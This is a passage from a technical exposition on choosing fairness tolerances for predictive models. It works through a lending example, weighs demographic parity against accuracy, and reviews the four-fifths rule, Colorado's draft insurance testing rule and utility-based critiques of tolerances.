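- If ε limits the root-mean-square gap over all ranks (the Wasserstein-2 distance), the rule multiplies every gap by the same factor. This is shrinking.
- If ε limits the average absolute gap (Wasserstein-1), the rule subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets the smaller ones to zero. This is soft-thresholding.
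- If ε limits the largest gap, the rule cuts every larger gap down to ε and leaves the others alone. This is clipping.

Suppose that the scores are calibrated, and that a second model has the same mean predictions as the lender's but a gap of 0.05 in the lower half of the ranks and 0.25 in the upper half. The table compares a constant shift that halves the gap in means with the three rules, each set to a tolerance of half the original distance.

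| Adjustment | Gap, lower half | Gap, upper half | Gap in means | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Constant shift | −0.025 | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.00135 |
| Soft-thresholding | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.00150 |
| Clipping | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.0875 | 0.00188 |
| Shrinking | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.00195 |

The constant shift adds the least loss, but it reverses the gap in the lower half, where applicants from B score higher than applicants of the same rank in A. At exact equality of means, the gaps in the two halves would be −0.10 and +0.10. Demographic parity requires removing these gaps too, which would raise the added loss from 0.0054 to 0.0078.

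To apply any of the three rules, the lender needs scores for people whose data it did not use to train the model. It estimates the two curves from these scores, then adjusts the curves. A new applicant gets the adjusted score for their rank in their own group. Wang and colleagues prove that the adjusted curves never decrease, so nobody falls below a member of their own group whom they previously outscored.

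### Simulated data and Californian incomes

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data with two equal-sized groups, using 2,000 observations and 50 repetitions. With shrinking, a tolerance of half the original distance removed almost half of the gap on new data. Squared error rose about a quarter as much as it did at exact parity, which matches the formula. In a second simulation, where the groups differed mostly in the upper tail, clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged in a representative run.

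At half tolerance, clipping had the lowest error in both simulations. This doesn't make it the best rule, because a tolerance of half the largest gap is a different requirement from a tolerance of half the average gap. In the first simulation, the largest gap after clipping was 2.46, while the average gap after soft-thresholding was 1.02.

A third simulation had groups with 20%, 30% and 50% of the population, whose outcomes averaged 1, 3 and 5. At half tolerance, the smallest group's curve moved by 1.58 and the largest group's by 0.54. Most of this difference comes from group size, because the overall loss counts each person equally, so moving a small group adds less loss than moving a large group by the same amount. The way to fit the three means into a band of width 2 with the least added loss is to raise the smallest group by 1.43, lower the largest by 0.57 and leave the middle one alone.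 Half tolerance recovered 75% of the accuracy lost at exact parity.

Their real data are the 2018 American Community Survey records of 207,019 Californian adults with positive incomes. A gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, predicted the logarithm of income from nine features such as education, occupation and hours worked. Race was not one of the features, but the adjustment used it. For white and non-white adults, the main results were:

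| | White and non-white adults | White, Black and Asian adults |
|---|---|---|
| R² lost at exact parity | 0.0078 | 0.0099 |
| The same, as a share of R² | 1.34% | 1.73% |
| Fall in the largest gap on new data | over 90% | 70.7% |

The original gap between white and non-white adults was 0.19 on the log scale, or a factor of about 1.2 in income. Incomes within each group vary far more than that, which helps explain why parity reduced accuracy so little.

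A tolerance near half the original gap recovered about 61% of the lost R², less than the 73% that the quadratic formula gives for that tolerance. Part of the shortfall comes from passing each score through an estimated rank, which loses some accuracy regardless of fairness. The unadjusted model skips this step, and R² jumped by 0.0008 at the last setting, where the step disappeared. Without that jump, the share recovered would be about 68%.

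"Exact parity" in these results applies to the fitted curves, not to predictions for new people. With three groups, the largest gap on new data fell from 0.279 to 0.082 rather than to zero, because the estimated curves and ranks don't transfer perfectly to a new sample. The widest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance, although about three quarters of the sample was white. An auditor who compared each group only with white adults would have missed it. These results come from a single split of the data, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

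### Keeping a fraction of the unfairness

A tolerance can also be set relative to the original model's unfairness. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, let the user choose a fraction α of that unfairness to keep. They measure unfairness as the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein-2 distances from the groups' distributions to a common distribution, chosen to make that average as small as possible. For two groups, this is r_A r_B times the squared distance between their distributions.

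On this measure, the original unfairness of the best predictor equals the loss that exact demographic parity adds. The best predictor that keeps a fraction α is a mixture of two others:

f_α = √α × (original prediction) + (1 − √α) × (exactly fair prediction).

With this adjustment, reducing unfairness to a fraction α of its original value adds (1 − √α)² times as much loss as exact parity does. Halving unfairness (α = 1/2) therefore adds about 8.6% as much loss. Unfairness here is the square of the gap, so halving it leaves 71% of the gap, and the lender's gap would fall from 0.15 to 0.106. Halving the gap itself requires α = 1/4 and adds a quarter as much loss as exact parity, the same fraction as with the constant shift. A contract that promises to "halve unfairness" should therefore specify whether that means the gap or its square.

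Minimising the loss plus λ times the unfairness gives the same family of predictors. Each predictor keeps 1/(1 + λ) of the gap, so setting λ = 1 halves it.

Chzhen and Schreuder also let the user choose the weights of the groups. Weights in proportion to group size minimise the overall loss and move the smaller group's mean furthest. Equal weights would put both of the lender's means at 0.625 and B's loss at 0.2056. Inverse weights, which count the smaller group more, would put the means at 0.61 and B's loss at 0.2036, below the ceiling of 0.205, and would add 0.0063 to the overall loss. Here the choice of weights determines how the added loss is divided between the groups, which readers could not learn from the tolerance alone.

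With a finite sample, setting the mixture at α doesn't guarantee that the result meets the constraint. Chzhen and Schreuder derive a correction for a linear model in which the groups differ only by a constant. The corrected rule keeps less of the gap than α allows. If the margin for estimation error is a fifth of the measured unfairness (both in unsquared units), the rule keeps 80% of the gap that α allows. If the margin is larger than the measured unfairness, the rule imposes exact equality.

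*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) uses the same mixture for linear models whose features may vary more in one group than in another. It splits unfairness into two parts, the variance between groups in mean prediction and the variance between groups in the standard deviation of predictions. Shifting each group's predictions by a constant removes only the first part.

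The split shows how much more error demographic parity would add than equal means would. If the lender's scores are calibrated, their standard deviations are 0.224 in A and 0.218 in B. If the two distributions also have the same shape, the second part is less than 0.00001, compared with 0.0054 for the first, so full parity would add almost no error beyond that from equalizing the means. Tierny and colleagues assume normally distributed features. Differences in shape, like those in the table of quantile gaps, can make the extra error much larger.

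### When the lender doesn't know the group

A lender that is not allowed to record an applicant's group could guess it from other features and shift the scores accordingly. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of each group. Then 80% of A's applicants get A's shift of −0.06 and the other 20% get B's shift of +0.09, so A's average shift is −0.03. By the same calculation, B's average shift is +0.06. The gap shrinks by 0.09 instead of 0.15, leaving a gap of 0.06. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that such plug-in methods generally fail to achieve fairness. In the paper's example, the original gap between the distributions remained after a guessed group was plugged in.

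A better adjustment depends on how strongly a person's features x indicate their group. Define

t(x) = P(A | x)/r_A − P(B | x)/r_B,

which is positive when the features are more typical of A. If h(x) is the change to a person's score, the gap in means changes by E[h(x) t(x)]. The cheapest change is then proportional to −t(x), and it adds (D − ε)²/E[t²] to the loss, provided that the original model is the best one for those features. When the features reveal everybody's group, E[t²] is 1/(r_A r_B), and the earlier formula returns.

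When only the guessed group is available, E[t²] falls from 4.17 to 1.46. Closing the gap then adds 0.0154 to the loss, almost three times as much as when groups are known. The adjustment lowers scores by 0.11 for people guessed to be in A and raises them by 0.14 for people guessed to be in B. One in five members of B would be mistaken for members of A and have their scores lowered, even though the adjustment is meant to raise B's scores.

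Generali Lince and colleagues use the same quantity t(x) to adjust whole distributions, and compare two penalties on the remaining difference. A penalty based on the squared Wasserstein distance moves nearly everyone part of the way. With a penalty based on total variation, the method pairs people across groups and gives both the same prediction only if the loss in accuracy is smaller than the penalty. Otherwise it changes neither, so the pairs with the most different predictions tend to be left unchanged. Clipping does roughly the opposite, acting on the largest gaps first. The total variation penalty is therefore a poor choice for someone who worries most about large differences.

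### Errors that parity makes unavoidable

In Chzhen and Schreuder's framework, the error that exact parity adds is a minimum over all predictors, including those that use the group, so no training method can avoid it. They also prove that if a method learns from a sample and, with high probability, keeps at most a fraction α of the original unfairness, its error is at least the larger of two terms, one for statistical estimation and one for fairness. More data reduces the first term but not the second, which is (1 − √α)² times the original unfairness.

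For yes/no decisions, Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. If 70% of a group would repay and the lender approves 60%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. So if 70% of one group and 55% of the other would repay, and the lender approves the same share q of each, its error rates add up to at least |0.70 − q| + |0.55 − q|, which is never less than 0.15. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 0.075 or more. If the approval rates may differ by up to ε, the sum must be at least 0.15 − ε by the same argument.

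*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the result to numerical predictions. It implies that the groups' mean squared errors must add up to at least half the squared difference between their average outcomes, or 0.01125 for the lender. This bound requires only that the groups' average predictions be equal. If both averages are m, the mean squared errors add up to at least (0.70 − m)² + (0.55 − m)², which is smallest at m = 0.625, where it equals 0.01125.

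These bounds apply even to a predictor that would otherwise be perfect, so they are general but weak. The lender's group losses already add up to 0.36, mostly because repayment is hard to predict, so a lower bound of 0.01125 rules out nothing. Zhao also gives a version for noisy outcomes and approximate parity, which subtracts ε and twice the sum of the groups' unavoidable errors. If the lender's model is the best possible, those root-mean-square errors are 0.40 and 0.45, which makes the bound negative. For squared loss, the shift formula is more useful because it measures the increase in loss over the lender's current model.

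Zhao's setting forbids the predictor to use the group, although the arithmetic above holds either way. He also claims that, without noise, parity adds more error for a predictor that can use the group than for one that can't. His reason is that both have the same options once parity is required. The claim can't be true in general. A predictor that can use the group can always ignore it. When the group adds nothing to what the features reveal, the best unconstrained predictor is the same in both cases, so access to the group can reduce the error that parity adds but can't increase it.

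Zhao's warning about small groups is more convincing. If group B made up 10% of applicants instead of 40%, exact equality of means would add only 0.0020 to the lender's overall loss. But B's scores would move by 0.135, and B's loss would rise by 0.018, more than twice the rise in the original example. The overall loss would rise less because the larger score changes would affect fewer people. Zhao therefore recommends averaging the groups' errors with equal weights.

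These results don't imply that a fairer model must be less accurate than the one in use, which may not be the best available. In Zhao's experiment on law school data, a penalty on differences between groups reduced the largest gap in cumulative shares from 0.296 to 0.116, while the overall error fell from 0.034 to 0.030. He attributes the lower error to a side effect of the training method. All the losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded outcomes, so if those outcomes are biased, some of the measured loss may come from correcting the bias. Zhao cites work by Blum and Stangl in which a fairness constraint helps recover the best classifier from biased labels.

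### Thresholds for yes/no decisions

When the lender turns scores into decisions, it can adjust the cut-off for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) shows how to find the best cut-offs for equalized odds within any tolerance r.

Each group has a convex region of pairs of false and true positive rates that it can reach with one cut-off or a random choice between several. We choose one point from each group's region to minimise the loss from wrong decisions, while ensuring that neither rate differs between groups by more than r. The loss and the constraints are all linear in the chosen rates, so this is a linear program, which existing software solves quickly.

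At r = 0, every group has to use the same point. Usually that point is on the edge of the worst-served group's region and inside the others, which means that the lender must make some decisions in the better-served groups at random. Suppose the lender approves 20% of defaulters in each group, and its scores then let it approve 70% of good borrowers in A but at most 60% in B. If it keeps the false positive rates at 20%, the error rates are:

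| Tolerance | Good borrowers approved in A | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70% | 0.270 | 0.310 | 0.286 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 0.305 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 60% | 0.340 | 0.310 | 0.328 |

This is levelling down again, since nobody in B gains. The loss is proportional to the reduction in the gap, so halving the gap causes half the loss of closing it, rather than a quarter. In general, the loss curve of a linear program is convex and made of straight pieces. Halving the original gap therefore causes at most half the loss of closing it, and can cause exactly half, as it does here.

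A simulation by Wang and colleagues, with 4,000 observations and one split of the data, fits this pattern. They clipped a classifier's scores and then measured the accuracy of its decisions. Reducing the gap on new data by 35% lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. Exact parity lowered it to 70.2%, about three times the loss. They had chosen the clipping rule for squared loss, so a rule designed for decisions might have done better.

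### Comparing methods at the same tolerance

Researchers long assumed that setting a separate cut-off for each group was a crude baseline, and hundreds of papers reported more accurate ways of equalising error rates. Cruz and Hardt argue that two mistakes produced many of the reported improvements.

One was to compare methods at unequal tolerances. Many newer methods equalise error rates only approximately, while researchers usually applied group cut-offs at exact equality because a simple algorithm existed for that case. In the lender's table, a new method with a gap of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.307 would appear to beat cut-offs at exact equality, which have an error rate of 0.328. But the cut-offs also reach 0.307 at a tolerance of 0.05, so the new method's advantage comes entirely from its looser tolerance.

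The other mistake was to start from different models. A fairness method can look better at achieving fairness only because its underlying model predicts better. To separate the two, Cruz and Hardt reverse the adjustment, a step they call unprocessing. They take a model that a fairness method has produced and choose new group cut-offs for accuracy alone. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint, and they can then apply any tolerance to those same scores.

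Their main experiments use five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, such as income and employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records and four racial groups. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They unprocessed all of them, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and adjusted its cut-offs for tolerances in steps of 0.01. On separate test data, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The result held in all 11 settings they tried (11,000 models in total), including a survey of medical spending and versions with only two groups.

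Fairness methods can still be useful in training. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from one of these methods. Cruz and Hardt suggest that longer computation may explain some of the gains, since one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. The results support choosing the most accurate scores, however the lender obtained them, and then setting cut-offs by group.

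Theory gives a reason to expect this. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible in squared loss, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way of equalising error rates. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on tables of census data. But other researchers have constructed cases in which adjusting the cut-offs is far from optimal. Cruz and Hardt compared methods only for equalized odds, and they did not test images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible. Separate cut-offs also require the lender to use each applicant's group in the decision, so a lender that is not allowed to do this has more reason to build the constraint into training.

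## Setting the form and size of the tolerance

A lender that can shift its scores or set a separate cut-off for each group can reduce the gap between groups to any size, down to zero, and calculate what it would lose by doing so, but someone still has to choose the size. A figure such as 0.05 doesn't fully specify the tolerance, because what it allows depends on how the lender measures the distance between groups and which groups it compares.

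### Differences and ratios

A tolerance can limit the difference between two groups' rates or their ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher. Which of two gaps is worse often depends on the measure used.

| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 25% and 20% | 5 points | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 90% and 75% | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.40 |
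| 99% and 95% | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.20 |

In the first row, one group has half the other's chance of approval, but the gap is within any limit above one point. In the third row, the gap is 15 points, but the ratio is much closer to 1. A minimum ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the higher rate, so it is stricter than a five-point limit when the higher rate is below 25% and looser when it is above 25%.

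The difference between two groups' approval rates shows how many people are affected. Among 1,000 applicants from the less favoured group, a gap of one point means ten fewer approvals than at the other group's rate, and a gap of 15 points means 150 fewer. The ratio of the rates shows how an applicant's chances in one group compare with those in the other. When few people are selected, a limit on the difference can have no effect. For example, a company that hires 4% of the men who apply and none of the women stays within a five-point limit.

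The ratio has its own weakness because, unlike the difference, it depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. In the last row of the table, the approval rates are almost equal, but one group is refused five times as often as the other. The ratio of approvals is usually more informative for a scarce benefit such as a job, while the ratio of refusals is more informative for something that nearly everybody gets, such as basic insurance cover.

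Ratios suit premiums because a 5% difference stays 5% in any currency. They don't suit mean residuals, which can be zero or negative. The lender's mean residuals are both zero, so their ratio is undefined.

### Pairs of groups or the overall average

*Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) defines unfairness as the largest gap between two groups, while *Set to Be Fair* (Cohen, Denis and Hebiri, 2025) compares each group with the whole population. The two definitions agree for exact equality but not with a tolerance of ε, because the second allows one group to be ε above the overall average and another ε below it, which puts them 2ε apart.

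The groups' sizes determine how much of that extra room they can use. With two groups, the overall average is closer to the larger group's average, and the smaller group's distance from the overall average is the gap between the groups multiplied by the larger group's share. For the lender that share is 0.6, so a limit of 0.05 per group allows a gap of 0.083 between A and B. The same limit allows a gap of 0.10 between two groups of equal size and 0.056 with a 90/10 split.

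With three groups, the averages of two small minorities can differ by the full 2ε. Suppose 80% of applicants have an average score of 0.64, and two groups of 10% each average 0.59 and 0.69. The overall average is 0.64 and every group's average is within 0.05 of it, but the two minorities' averages differ by 0.10.

A third option is to require every group's average to be within ε of one reference group's average. If the reference group has the highest or lowest average, no two groups can differ by more than ε, but groups on opposite sides of the reference can differ by as much as 2ε. Limiting the gap between all pairs takes no extra work, because it only requires subtracting the lowest average from the highest, so there is little reason to accept the looser comparison unless a particular training method requires it.

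### A fixed gap or a share of the old one

In Chzhen and Schreuder's framework, the user keeps a fraction of the original model's unfairness. Cohen and colleagues find this kind of tolerance clearer than a fixed ε, which requires the user to choose a level of unfairness that "can be difficult to interpret and calibrate in practice". A fraction also has no units, so it means the same thing whether the loss is the squared error or half the squared error.

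But a fraction favours companies that start with a large gap. Suppose a second lender's mean predictions differ by 0.30. If both lenders halve their gaps, the first ends at 0.075 and the second at 0.15, which is where the first began. Applicants to the second lender have no reason to care that the gap used to be wider. A company that expects to be judged on improvement also has an incentive to present a crude first model. A fraction works well for comparing methods on the same data, or for setting a timetable of improvements from an agreed baseline, but deciding whether the remaining gap is acceptable requires a fixed number.

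### A limit on lost accuracy

Another approach is to set a minimum accuracy and look for the smallest gap. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, start from a benchmark, such as the credit score that a bank already uses. If the benchmark's average loss is L, they accept every model with a loss of at most (1 + δ)L, where δ might be 1%. Many models often predict about equally well, and the method finds the one with the smallest gap among these "good models". They set the limit on loss because a lender may not know what difference in average risk scores is acceptable, but can easily say what default rate it can bear.

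For the lender in the running example, the cost formula for constant shifts, 0.24 × (0.15 − ε)², gives the smallest gap for each permitted rise in its overall loss of 0.176:

| Permitted rise in overall loss | Smallest gap in mean prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.1% | 0.123 |
| 1% | 0.064 |
| 2% | 0.029 |
| 3.1% | 0 |

A fairness tolerance limits the gap and an accuracy tolerance limits the loss of accuracy. Both use the same trade-off curve, so they lead to the same set of models. They differ when the lender doesn't know the curve in advance. If closing the gap doesn't reduce accuracy, a fairness tolerance of 0.05 still lets the lender leave a gap of 0.05, while an accuracy tolerance reduces it to zero. If closing the gap greatly reduces accuracy, an accuracy tolerance may leave most of the gap in place, and the applicants bear the consequences.

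The percentage can also mislead, by making a drop in accuracy look smaller than it is. A 1% rise in the lender's loss is only about 0.0018. But most of the loss comes from outcomes that are hard to predict, and the model beats a constant prediction by only 0.054, so the lender would lose about 3% of that improvement. The noisier the outcomes, the more of its model's improvement a company can give up for the same percentage rise in loss.

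An auditor can use the same search to find the smallest and largest gaps among the good models and compare the benchmark's gap with them. In several areas of US law, companies whose decisions disadvantage a protected group have had to show that business necessity justifies those decisions. That is hard to show if an equally accurate model has a smaller gap. Coston and colleagues applied this audit to the COMPAS risk scores and found that COMPAS had a larger gap between black and white defendants than any of the good models. On a credit-scoring dataset, they built a model with a smaller gap than the benchmark's.

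An accuracy tolerance needs outcome data, which a bank doesn't have for the people it turned away. Coston and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from borrowers whose outcomes are known. This works only if, among applicants with the same recorded features, the bank's past decisions were unrelated to repayment. That assumption would fail if a loan officer turned people down after bad interviews and the interviews helped predict default.

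### The four-fifths rule

The best-known official threshold is a ratio. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group rate. Because this is a rule of thumb, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they matter both statistically and in practice, and larger ones may not if few people are involved.

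Selection rates of 2% and 1% therefore fail, and rates of 90% and 75% pass. In the small hiring table from Makhlouf and colleagues, the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's, which fails. If the predictor had selected one more of the five women, their rate would have exceeded the men's.

Denis and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as tolerating an unfairness of 0.2, measured as a difference in rates. This is equivalent to the rule only when the highest rate is 100%. Rates of 20% and 1% differ by 0.19 and would pass this test, although their ratio is 0.05. A paper that reports compliance with "the four-fifths rule" may therefore have tested a much weaker condition.

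The rule's legal standing weakened during 2026. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected that they encourage race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability, which holds an employer responsible for unequal results without proof of intent. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. NT Lakis considers the practical effect on private employers limited.

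For private employers, a decision by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, would matter more. The EEOC has put rescinding the guidelines on its regulatory agenda, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. By October 2026 the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. At that point the EEOC had not withdrawn the rule, but the Justice Department had rejected the guidelines that contain it. An employer that adopts 0.8 as its tolerance now needs a better reason than official practice.

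### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

In late September 2023 the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule with a numerical tolerance for testing whether life insurers comply with a 2021 state law. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, prohibits insurers from using outside data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other traits. The draft rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, covers life insurers that use data such as credit scores or purchasing habits to decide whom to insure and at what price.

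The insurer first estimates whether each applicant is Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander or White, using the applicant's name and location. It then tests its approvals:

1. It fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, that relates approval to estimated race. It may also allow for policy type, the sum insured, age, gender and tobacco use.
2. For each of the other groups, it checks whether the approval rate differs from that of White applicants with a p-value below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.) If no group's rate differs in this sense, the test ends.
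3. If there is such a difference, the insurer checks whether it amounts to five percentage points or more. If it is smaller, the test ends.
4. If the difference is five points or more, the insurer has to find out which variables contribute to it.

The test for premiums follows the same pattern, using a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover. The first threshold is for the p-value, and the second is a premium at least 5% above the average for all policies.

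Significance and size are separate questions, so it is sensible to ask about them separately. American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional association, objected in its comments on the draft that p-values depend on sample size. With 100,000 applicants in each of two groups and approval rates near 90%, even a gap of 0.3 points is significant. The five-point threshold screens out such small gaps, but it doesn't help when the samples are small. With 100 applicants in each group, approval rates of 90% and 85% don't differ significantly, so the test ends before anyone considers the size of the gap. Each group would need about 335 applicants for this gap to be significant and then be compared with the five-point threshold.

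The five-point limit also allows large relative differences in refusals. An insurer that refuses 1% of White applicants and 5% of Black applicants stays under the limit.

For premiums, the two steps use different comparisons. The p-value is for the difference from White policyholders, but the 5% threshold applies to the difference from the average of all policies, which includes the group being tested. Suppose White and Hispanic customers each hold half of an insurer's policies, and Hispanic customers pay 10% more. Their premium is then only 4.8% above the overall average, so the insurer passes.

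Under the draft, an insurer whose gap reaches five points must fit its model twice, with and without estimated race, and compare the coefficients of each outside variable. If a coefficient changes, even slightly, that variable is considered unfairly discriminatory and the insurer must remedy the problem. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that adding variables to a regression often changes the coefficients already in it. An insurer with a gap of 4.9 points would therefore have nothing more to do, while one with a gap of 5.0 points would very probably have to change its model. The draft doesn't explain why the threshold is five points. The Academy had no threshold of its own to recommend, but offered to help the state establish one.

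The law firm Debevoise warns in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that the estimates of race introduce a significant error rate. Such errors usually make gaps look smaller. If two groups of equal size have approval rates eight points apart, and the estimate is right for 80% of each group with mistakes unrelated to approval, the measured gap is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points, just under the threshold. A tolerance for estimated groups therefore has to be tighter than one for known groups to allow the same real gap.

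Colorado has not put the draft into force. In *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), reissued on October 22, the Colorado Division of Insurance stated that it had not yet adopted a regulation on quantitative testing, and it excused life insurers from describing such tests in their reports for 2024 and 2025. It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a summary by the compliance firm ResourcePro, there was still no testing rule then, and the exemption now also covers car and health insurers and lasts until the state adopts one.

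A separate regulation on governance does apply, and since October 15, 2025, it has covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers. According to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025), insurers must have procedures to determine whether their data and models result in unfair racial discrimination, and must correct any that testing detects. They have no official threshold to test against, so each insurer has to choose and defend its own.

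### When a small gap has large consequences

A threshold of five points is the same for a store card and a mortgage, though far more depends on the mortgage. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, make this into a general objection to tolerances. They assign a utility, a number for how good or bad a result is for the person, to each combination of decision and outcome. They then compare the average utility of the two groups. With yes/no decisions and outcomes,

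gap in average utility = U₁d₁ + U₂d₂ + U₃d₃.

The three d's are gaps between the groups in the share of people who are selected and succeed, the share who are rejected and would have failed, and the share who are selected. The U's are the stakes. U₁, for example, is how much better it is for a selected person to succeed than to fail.

Fadina and Schmidt prove that if d₁ or d₂ differs from zero by any amount, some choice of utilities makes the gap in average utility as large as one likes. They conclude that a decision process can satisfy a tiny tolerance and still be "maximally unfair". The proof depends on unlimited stakes. A gap of 0.001 produces a difference of a million only if success is worth a billion, which is more than any loan or university place is worth.

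Their next result shows that if none of the three stakes is larger than K and none of the three gaps is larger than ε, the protected group's disadvantage in average utility is at most 3εK. The disadvantage reaches this maximum only when all the stakes and gaps are at these limits and their effects add up, so it is usually much smaller.

The lender can use the bound to choose ε. Suppose the largest stake is $10,000 and the lender decides that the average benefit to applicants may differ between the groups by no more than $300. Dividing 300 by 3 × 10,000 gives a tolerance of 0.01. If the largest stake were $1,000, a tolerance of 0.10 would be enough. So the objection is a good argument against using the same tolerance everywhere, but it doesn't show that tolerances are useless.

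In their main example, a college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Of those admitted, 90% in the first group and 70% in the second complete their degrees. A completed degree is worth 170,000 and every other outcome counts as zero. The share of applicants who are admitted and graduate is 0.72 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, so the average benefit differs by 0.16 × 170,000 = 27,200 per applicant. If students who drop out owe 60,000, the difference is 36,800.

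The admission rates are exactly equal, so the example would pass at any tolerance, even ε = 0. The college compared the wrong average and should have used the share who are admitted and graduate, where the gap is large, at 0.16. A tolerance of 0.05 on that share would have revealed the problem.

Comparing admissions alone would also obstruct one of the remedies, which is to admit a larger share of the second group. Even if the college admitted everyone in the second group and 80% of the first, the second group's average benefit would still be 3,400 below the first group's. If places are limited to 1,000 and the second group makes up 250 of the 1,250 applicants, the college would have to admit about 97% of the second group and 76% of the first to equalize benefits. The gap in admission rates would be more than 20 points, and the college would have about nine fewer graduates in total. Raising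 completion rates in the second group is better, as Fadina and Schmidt conclude, but neither equal admission rates nor a tolerance on them would lead the college to do that.

Their mortgage example is a fairer test of a small ε. A bank accepts 80% of applicants from each group, and 95% of borrowers in one group and 90% in the other avoid default. The share of applicants who get a mortgage and keep up with it is therefore 0.76 in the first group and 0.72 in the second. Avoiding default is worth 150,000, so the gap of 0.04 is worth 6,000 per applicant on average. The gap looks harmless as a probability but is a considerable sum of money, even though the bank measured the right thing.

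Fadina and Schmidt show that equal selection rates guarantee equal average utility if selected people also succeed at the same rate in both groups and rejected people would have failed at the same rate in both. When the selection rates differ by up to ε, the average utilities differ by at most (1 + 2Γ)εK, where Γ is the higher of the success rate among the selected and the failure rate among the rejected. They present this as an improvement on 3εK, but the improvement is large only when Γ is small, which requires a predictor that is often wrong. At Γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.8εK.

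An average premium is already in money, so a tolerance of 5% on a premium of $500 is $25. But $25 matters more to a poor customer than to a rich one. Fadina and Schmidt use the same utilities for everybody and leave differences in wealth to later work.

### Exact equality as the default

If ε is zero, most of these choices disappear. Groups with the same nonzero average have a difference of zero and a ratio of one, whether we compare them with each other or with the overall average. We also don't have to justify a tolerance level. Denis and colleagues, who favour tolerances in practice, admit that the chosen level "has no convincing interpretation".

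They also prove that the most accurate classifier within a tolerance is either the unconstrained one, if its gap is already small enough, or one whose gap is exactly ε. This strengthens the case for exact equality. In practice, a developer who sets a tolerance of 0.05 and looks for the most accurate model is choosing a gap of 0.05 whenever the original gap was larger. As Wu and colleagues noted, people often know in advance which group that gap will disadvantage.

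Cohen and colleagues keep exact equality but let the classifier return several possible labels for a difficult case. An answer counts as correct if it includes the true label. The fairness condition is that each label appears in the answers equally often for every group, and a separate limit controls the average number of labels per answer. Allowing more labels recovers some of the accuracy lost to the fairness condition. This is useful for sorting images or documents that a person will look at afterwards. A lender can't use it, because a loan application needs a single answer, either yes or no.

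The usual argument for a tolerance is that exact equality can raise the loss substantially, and that with squared loss, closing the last part of the gap raises it the most. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the increase. For the lender, exact equality of mean predictions adds 0.0054 to a loss of 0.176, which is a weak reason for a tolerance. A better reason is that exact equality conflicts with another requirement or harms the group the criterion is meant to help.

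Fadina and Schmidt mention another reason for a tolerance. Probabilities have to be estimated, so even a gap of zero in the data doesn't guarantee a gap of zero in the population. This justifies a margin for error when testing a model, but not building the model with a gap. Colorado's draft at least treated chance and the size of the gap separately, using the p-value for chance and the five points for size.

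Exact equality is a reasonable default for mean predictions, and anyone who wants a tolerance should justify it. Exact equality is the wrong default for accuracy parity, because it can require making predictions worse for one group without improving them for any other. A ceiling on each group's loss is a better requirement there.

The lender can get a tolerance for mean predictions out of its other commitments. Exact equality would break a ceiling of 0.205 on group B's loss, unless the lender accepted a wrong forecast of total repayments. The smallest gap that respects both the ceiling and the forecast is the solution of

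0.20 + 0.36 × (0.15 − ε)² = 0.205,

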